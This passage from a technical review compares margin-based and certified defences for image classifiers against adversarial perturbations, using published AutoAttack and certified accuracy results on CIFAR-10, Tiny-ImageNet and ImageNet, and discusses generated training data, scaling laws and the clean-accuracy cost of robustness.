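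Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, went further by changing the architecture. They prove that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, which keeps the Lipschitz bound tight and avoids the difficulty that undermined Wu and Yu's orthogonality penalty. Its training updates keep the weight matrices orthogonal. The network scales to between one and two billion parameters. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, it improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues also report the best clean and certified accuracy to date among such networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

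Smoothing remains competitive at larger radii. In the later test, MACER certified 55.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 without synthetic data, while BRONet, which used synthetic data, certified slightly fewer at a radius of 0.42. However, MACER's clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower, and its certificates are probabilistic.

A certificate can still greatly understate robustness. For the medium BRONet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, certified accuracy was 40.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.6%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, which are 22 points apart. At 36/255, the gap was only about six points.

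A certificate in one norm also offers limited protection in another. Under an ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 8/255, the large BRONet kept only 21.0% accuracy. SABR, one of the methods Lai and colleagues list for that norm, has 35.3% certified accuracy at the same budget, but just 52.0% clean accuracy. At the smaller budget of 2/255, STAPS has 62.7% certified accuracy and 79.8% clean accuracy, well ahead of MMR with adversarial training, which reached 45.8% certified and 64.6% clean.

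## Accuracy and robustness of the methods beside current defences

The published scores of average-margin methods come from tests of very different strength, so they do not form a ranking. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Distance rewarded | Estimate used in training | Weighting | Training cost | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olfat and Aswani's linear term | Score of a linear classifier | Exact | Equal, no cap | About that of an SVM | ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier |
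| Wu and Yu's penalty | Feature-space margin | Last-layer score differences | Equal up to a cap | About that of ordinary training | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| Large-margin loss | Input-space margin | First-order, at the image | Equal up to a cap | 1.2 to 1.6 times ordinary training | AutoAttack |
| Deep Defense | Margin divided by image norm | DeepFool | Exponential, favours small margins | High, so used for fine-tuning | PGD, 1,000 steps |
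| Effective-margin penalty | Input-space margin | Steepness of the logits | Equal | One or more extra backward passes | AutoAttack, only with adversarial training |
| MMA | Input-space margin | PGD and bisection | Equal up to a cap | Slightly above adversarial training | AutoAttack |
| DyART | Input-space margin | FAB on a soft boundary | Nearly equal up to a cap | 2.2 times adversarial training | AutoAttack |
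| MMR | Distances to the boundary and the linear region's edge | Closed form | Equal up to a cap | No attack needed | Exact verification |
| Certificate regularisation | Certified radius | Logit margin of a Lipschitz network | Equal, no cap | No attack needed | Proof |
| MACER | Certified radius | 16 noisy copies per image | Equal up to a cap | Below adversarial training of a smoothed classifier | Proof at 99.9% confidence |

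The large-margin loss had almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and Wu and Yu's high scores were measured only against PGD. Among the methods that offer no proof of robustness, only MMA and DyART have kept substantial accuracy under AutoAttack without being combined with another defence. We can compare these two most directly with adversarial training.

### What the weight and the cap do

DyART's margin penalty has three settings that shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness: the weight λ, the training cap, and α. A larger α puts more emphasis on small margins.

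Xu and colleagues published AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for twelve combinations of these settings. The table shows six of them, with accuracies in percent and distances in units of 1/255. The last column is the mean margin capped at 16/255, calculated for this report by the trapezium rule from the accuracies at budgets of 0, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16.

| α | Training cap | λ | Clean | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Mean capped margin |
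|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,000 | 85.10 | 54.78 | 21.55 | 8.65 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,000 | 85.55 | 54.69 | 20.79 | 8.62 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 86.36 | 53.93 | 20.08 | 8.59 |
| 0 | 20 | 500 | 83.64 | 54.21 | 23.85 | 8.64 |
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 82.23 | 54.82 | 24.80 | 8.66 |
| 5 | 32 | 500 | 81.52 | 53.50 | 26.30 | 8.57 |

Raising the cap from 16 to 20, with α = 0 and λ = 1,000, lowers clean accuracy by 2.9 points and raises accuracy at a budget of 16 by 3.3 points. Accuracy at a budget of 8 hardly changes. Doubling λ at a cap of 20 has a similar but smaller effect. Raising α increases clean accuracy but reduces robustness at large budgets.

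These settings mainly trade accuracy at small perturbation budgets against accuracy at large ones, and change average robustness much less. Clean accuracy varies by almost five points across the twelve models, but the mean capped margin stays between 8.57 and 8.67. The average margin is therefore a poor guide for choosing between them, and a user has to decide which budgets matter. A higher cap in the evaluation would favour the model in the bottom row, which still classifies 26% of images correctly at a budget of 16.

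Too large a λ lowers both clean and robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Xu and colleagues raised λ from 500 to 1,000 and then to 2,000, with α = 0 and a cap of 20. Clean accuracy fell from 49.2% to 43.9% and then to 42.2%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 17.2% to 17.5% and then fell to 16.6%.

TRADES behaves similarly. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) varied the weight of its robustness term in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4%. Both accuracies were lower at a weight of 8 than at 5.

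Some researchers limit margins on purpose. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which recovers clean accuracy by shrinking margins that adversarial training has made needlessly wide. A cap on the margin is milder because it only stops rewarding such margins.

### Eight methods on one network

Xu and colleagues used eight methods to train the same architecture, WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network with depth 28 and width factor 10), and attacked each trained model with AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm.

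Besides the methods already described, they included three variants of adversarial training. MART puts extra weight on misclassified examples, and MAIL-TRADES weights examples by their logit margins. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the network's weights during training as well as its inputs. The table uses the same units as before:

| Training | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | Mean capped margin |
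|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 | 8.62 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 | 8.57 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 78.33 | 70.82 | 53.92 | 35.24 | 20.40 | 8.51 |
| MART | 83.37 | 76.58 | 70.19 | 52.91 | 35.16 | 18.80 | 8.37 |
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 | 8.34 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96 | 77.65 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 31.57 | 16.98 | 8.07 |
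| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 | 7.34 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 19.01 | 7.55 | 6.78 |

MMA aims to maximise the average margin but has the second-smallest average here. Adversarial training beats it on clean images and at all five budgets, so the choice of cap cannot explain MMA's low average, at least for caps up to 16/255. TRADES, which trains at one fixed budget, has the second-largest average. Having the right objective evidently matters less than finding the nearest boundary point and following the correct gradient, and MMA has weaknesses in both.

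DyART's lead over TRADES in mean capped margin is too small to be decisive. Each published accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 0.3 points. If all of one model's errors went in the same direction, its mean capped margin would shift by 0.03 or 0.04, nearly as much as the 0.05 gap between the methods (own calculation). The methods differ more clearly in how their accuracy changes with the perturbation budget. DyART has 2.6 points more clean accuracy, while TRADES is more accurate at budgets of 12 and 16.

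The ranking also depends on the cap. With a cap of 8/255, the averages are 5.69 for DyART, 5.64 for adversarial training, 5.61 for AWP and 5.59 for TRADES (own calculation). Adversarial training moves from fifth place to second because it does well at small budgets and poorly at large ones.

Xu and colleagues chose the settings for the best robust accuracy at 8/255, so other settings might give these methods larger average margins. With α = 5, a cap of 20 and λ = 1,000, DyART's average rises to 8.67. Tuning might also raise the average for TRADES, but Xu and colleagues show only one setting. At 8/255, six of the twelve DyART models have lower robust accuracy than TRADES and six have higher.

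Changing the network can matter more than choosing among the best losses. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison after replacing batch normalisation, which rescales features using the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone. They also halved the number of training epochs. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 50.0% for DyART, 49.3% for TRADES, 46.3% for adversarial training and 38.6% for MMA. These four methods kept their order, but each lost between 4.7 and 6.9 points.

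DyART did better on Tiny-ImageNet, where Xu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and did not test MMA:

| Training | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | Mean capped margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 49.71 | 39.30 | 30.69 | 18.02 | 10.08 | 5.65 | 3.44 |
| MART | 45.51 | 36.68 | 29.15 | 17.79 | 9.91 | 5.31 | 3.28 |
| TRADES | 46.68 | 37.84 | 29.85 | 16.76 | 8.97 | 4.43 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial training | 48.09 | 38.82 | 30.18 | 16.46 | 7.74 | 3.05 | 3.19 |

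DyART leads in every column, and its mean capped margin is 5% above MART's. Most of that lead comes from clean images and small budgets. At 8/255, DyART's lead is only 0.23 points, and five of the twelve DyART settings that Xu and colleagues report for this data set exceed MART at that budget. The results support DyART as a competitive but slower alternative to adversarial training.

### What the RobustBench leaders owe to data, scale and loss

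The best current defences are far ahead of every model in that comparison. When RobustBench published its leaderboard in late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 65.87% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model in July 2026 had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The 98 models it lists for this perturbation budget date from 2018 to 2024, and the top one is from 2024.

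We can trace most of the way from an ordinary TRADES model to this record through published results. Clean and AutoAttack accuracies are in percent:

| Change from the row above | Network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: TRADES on the original data | WRN-28-10 | None | 84.55 | 54.37 | |
| Add generated images | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 9.0 |
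| More generated images | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 1.2 |
| Longer training, larger batches | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 92.27 | 67.17 | 2.6 |
| Larger network, slightly longer training | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 | 3.5 |
| Still larger network, more data | WRN-94-16 | About 500 million | 93.68 | 73.71 | 3.0 |
| MeanSparse step after training | WRN-94-16 | None added | 93.6 | 75.28 | 1.6 |

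The first five rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the sixth from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Every row uses the TRADES loss, so none of the 21-point gain comes from a new training loss. The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps, and some rows change several things at once. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the four losses with the highest accuracy at 8/255 are within 1.5 points of each other.

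Generated images help because adversarial training overfits badly on the 50,000 original images. Without generated images, Wang and colleagues' model reached its best AutoAttack accuracy, 54.4%, after 91 of 400 epochs and then fell to 45.3%. By the end, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. With 500,000 or more generated images, the decline disappeared. Overfitting also limits any margin penalty, because the penalty widens margins on training images but may not widen them on test images (own inference).

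The quality of the images matters as well as their number. Wang and colleagues generated images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in a series of steps. Robust accuracy was 57.8% with 5 steps, which produced poor images, and 63.4% with 20 steps. An earlier defence had needed 100 million images from an older generator to reach 63.4%, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

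Bartoldson and colleagues turned these observations into a scaling law. For a network with N parameters and D training images, they fitted the loss as

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and both B and E depend on image quality. With good images, the law recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate. The previous record holder had too many parameters for its amount of data. A network with fewer than a third as many, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was about one point more robust.

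The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified. The human labellers averaged 90.5% accuracy on the attacked test set, assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing object of another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

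The sample of labellers is small, but if a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, a penalty with a cap of 16/255 or 32/255 rewards the network for keeping some labels after they stop being correct. This is another reason for a moderate cap, ideally one that varies between images (own inference).

The last step in the table, *MeanSparse* (2024), needs no further training. It inserts an operator before every activation function in an adversarially trained network. The operator replaces feature values close to the feature's training-set mean with that mean, which blocks small variations an attacker could exploit and has almost no effect on clean accuracy. Within the blocked range, the operator's output is constant and its gradient is zero, which may hinder gradient attacks. The gain of 1.6 points therefore deserves more caution than the gains from data and scale (own inference).

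More recent work still builds on adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as well as the images it generates. Training the classifier to align its own representations with the diffusion model's improved adversarial training consistently across settings and data sets.

### DyART with generated data

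The best test of a margin penalty against current practice is to give both the same extra data. Xu and colleagues trained DyART on 10 million images from the diffusion model that Wang and colleagues used, with the same WRN-28-10 architecture. The nearest TRADES runs are:

| Training | Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 10 million | 1,200 | 1,024 | 93.69 | 63.89 |
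| TRADES | 10 million | 400 | 512 | 91.25 | 64.19 |
| TRADES | 20 million | 1,200 | 2,048 | 92.43 | 66.31 |

With equally long training, TRADES is 2.4 points more robust than DyART, while DyART is 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. The larger number of images used with TRADES explains little of the robustness gap, since going from 10 to 20 million images added only 0.1 points of robustness in Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs.

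DyART may make the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as TRADES, but at a different point. In Wang and colleagues' tests, lowering the robustness weight of TRADES from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0. If the same changes applied to the 1,200-epoch run, TRADES would match DyART's clean accuracy and still have about 65.3% robust accuracy, 1.4 points more than DyART (own extrapolation). That estimate is rough, and Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to tune DyART for the larger data set and used a lower learning rate than Wang and colleagues. Even so, DyART's small lead on the original data did not carry over to the larger set.

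Extra data and longer training increased DyART's average margin far more than the penalty did. Together they raised the mean margin, capped at 16/255, from 8.62 to 9.91 (15%), while replacing adversarial training with DyART on the original data had raised it by 3% (own calculation). Most of the 15% gain was at small and medium budgets, and accuracy at 16/255 rose by only two points.

### Margin-based defences since 2025

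Two recent defences use distances or class separation and have published AutoAttack scores. Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, compare their own method, NNPRAT, with several others on a ResNet-18. One of these is DWL-SAT, a 2025 method that measures each example's distance to the boundary with FAB and converts it into an exponential weight within a TRADES-style loss. DWL-SAT thus combines DyART's way of measuring distance with GAIRAT's idea of reweighting. The comparison also includes squeeze training, which penalises differences between the most harmful and most helpful perturbations of an image. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are in percent:

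| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | SVHN PGD | SVHN AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.78 | 51.30 | 47.63 | 51.18 | 45.96 |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.76 | 49.37 | 54.49 | 49.51 |
| MART | 80.70 | 54.02 | 47.49 | 54.70 | 44.98 |
| Squeeze training | 83.10 | 54.62 | 50.50 | 56.35 | 50.54 |
| DWL-SAT | 80.60 | 52.10 | 47.90 | 57.30 | 46.10 |
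| NNPRAT | 81.26 | 54.82 | 49.14 | 56.61 | 48.35 |

On CIFAR-10, DWL-SAT is 0.3 points more accurate than adversarial training under AutoAttack but 2.2 points less accurate on clean images. TRADES beats it on both measures. On SVHN, DWL-SAT has the highest PGD accuracy of the methods compared, but its accuracy falls by 11 points under AutoAttack, compared with 5 for TRADES. Weighting examples by distance seems to have made the model look more robust under PGD than it is, as happened with GAIRAT. The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

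NNPRAT aims at separation in the network's output space instead of distance in input space. For each attacked image, it finds the closest example of another class in the batch and is meant to remove the part of the image's output vector that points towards this neighbour. With z for the image's logits and z* for the neighbour's, the published formula is

z′ = z − λ · (z·z* / ‖z‖²) · z

As printed, the formula subtracts a multiple of z, not of z*, so the step only rescales the logits and removes nothing in the neighbour's direction. With the published λ of 0.001 and two vectors of similar length and direction, the logits shrink by about 0.1% (own calculation). Rescaling lowers the last layer's Lipschitz constant, which Singh and colleagues argue improves robustness, but it also lowers the logit margin by the same factor, so the guaranteed distance to the boundary stays the same. NNPRAT's improvement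 over MART, on which it builds, must have another cause unless the code differs from the formula.

NNPRAT also compares better with other defences under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it has the highest PGD accuracy in the table but falls behind TRADES and squeeze training under AutoAttack. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, its PGD accuracy is again the highest at 58.4%, but its AutoAttack accuracy of 51.3% is 1.6 points below that of TRADES. Its best result relative to other methods is on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the data set, where its AutoAttack accuracy of 26.3% is half a point above the next best.

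Like DyART, *MemLoss* addresses the conflict between updates. Mahdi and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional data and found that a boundary adjusted to one epoch's adversarial examples could misclassify those from the previous epoch. They therefore store earlier adversarial examples and add them to the TRADES loss, giving more weight to those the network now misclassifies. The method needs no margin estimate or extra attack.

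### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

Papers on defences usually compare a model's clean accuracy with that of other robust models, which understates the loss relative to ordinary models. Bunzel compared 184 RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and 3.5 on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ2 budget. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. When these are excluded, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points.

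An ordinary WRN-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10. Trained on the original data, DyART was 10.5 points below this baseline, MMA 12.8 and TRADES 13.1. With generated data, DyART's gap shrank to 2.3 points (own calculation) and its robust accuracy rose by nine points. The new gap somewhat understates the loss, since an ordinary network might also improve with the extra images, but the reduction is still large. Much of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from a shortage of data and training, not from a conflict between the two goals.

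The theory of Morris and colleagues is compatible with this. Their bound on the distance between the best robust classifier and the most accurate one also covers finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows like (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of input dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is at least about 10^6,900 examples, ignoring constant factors (own calculation). A few million generated images already help so much presumably because real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem explains why the loss of accuracy from robustness can shrink as data grow, but it gives no estimate of that loss at any realistic sample size.
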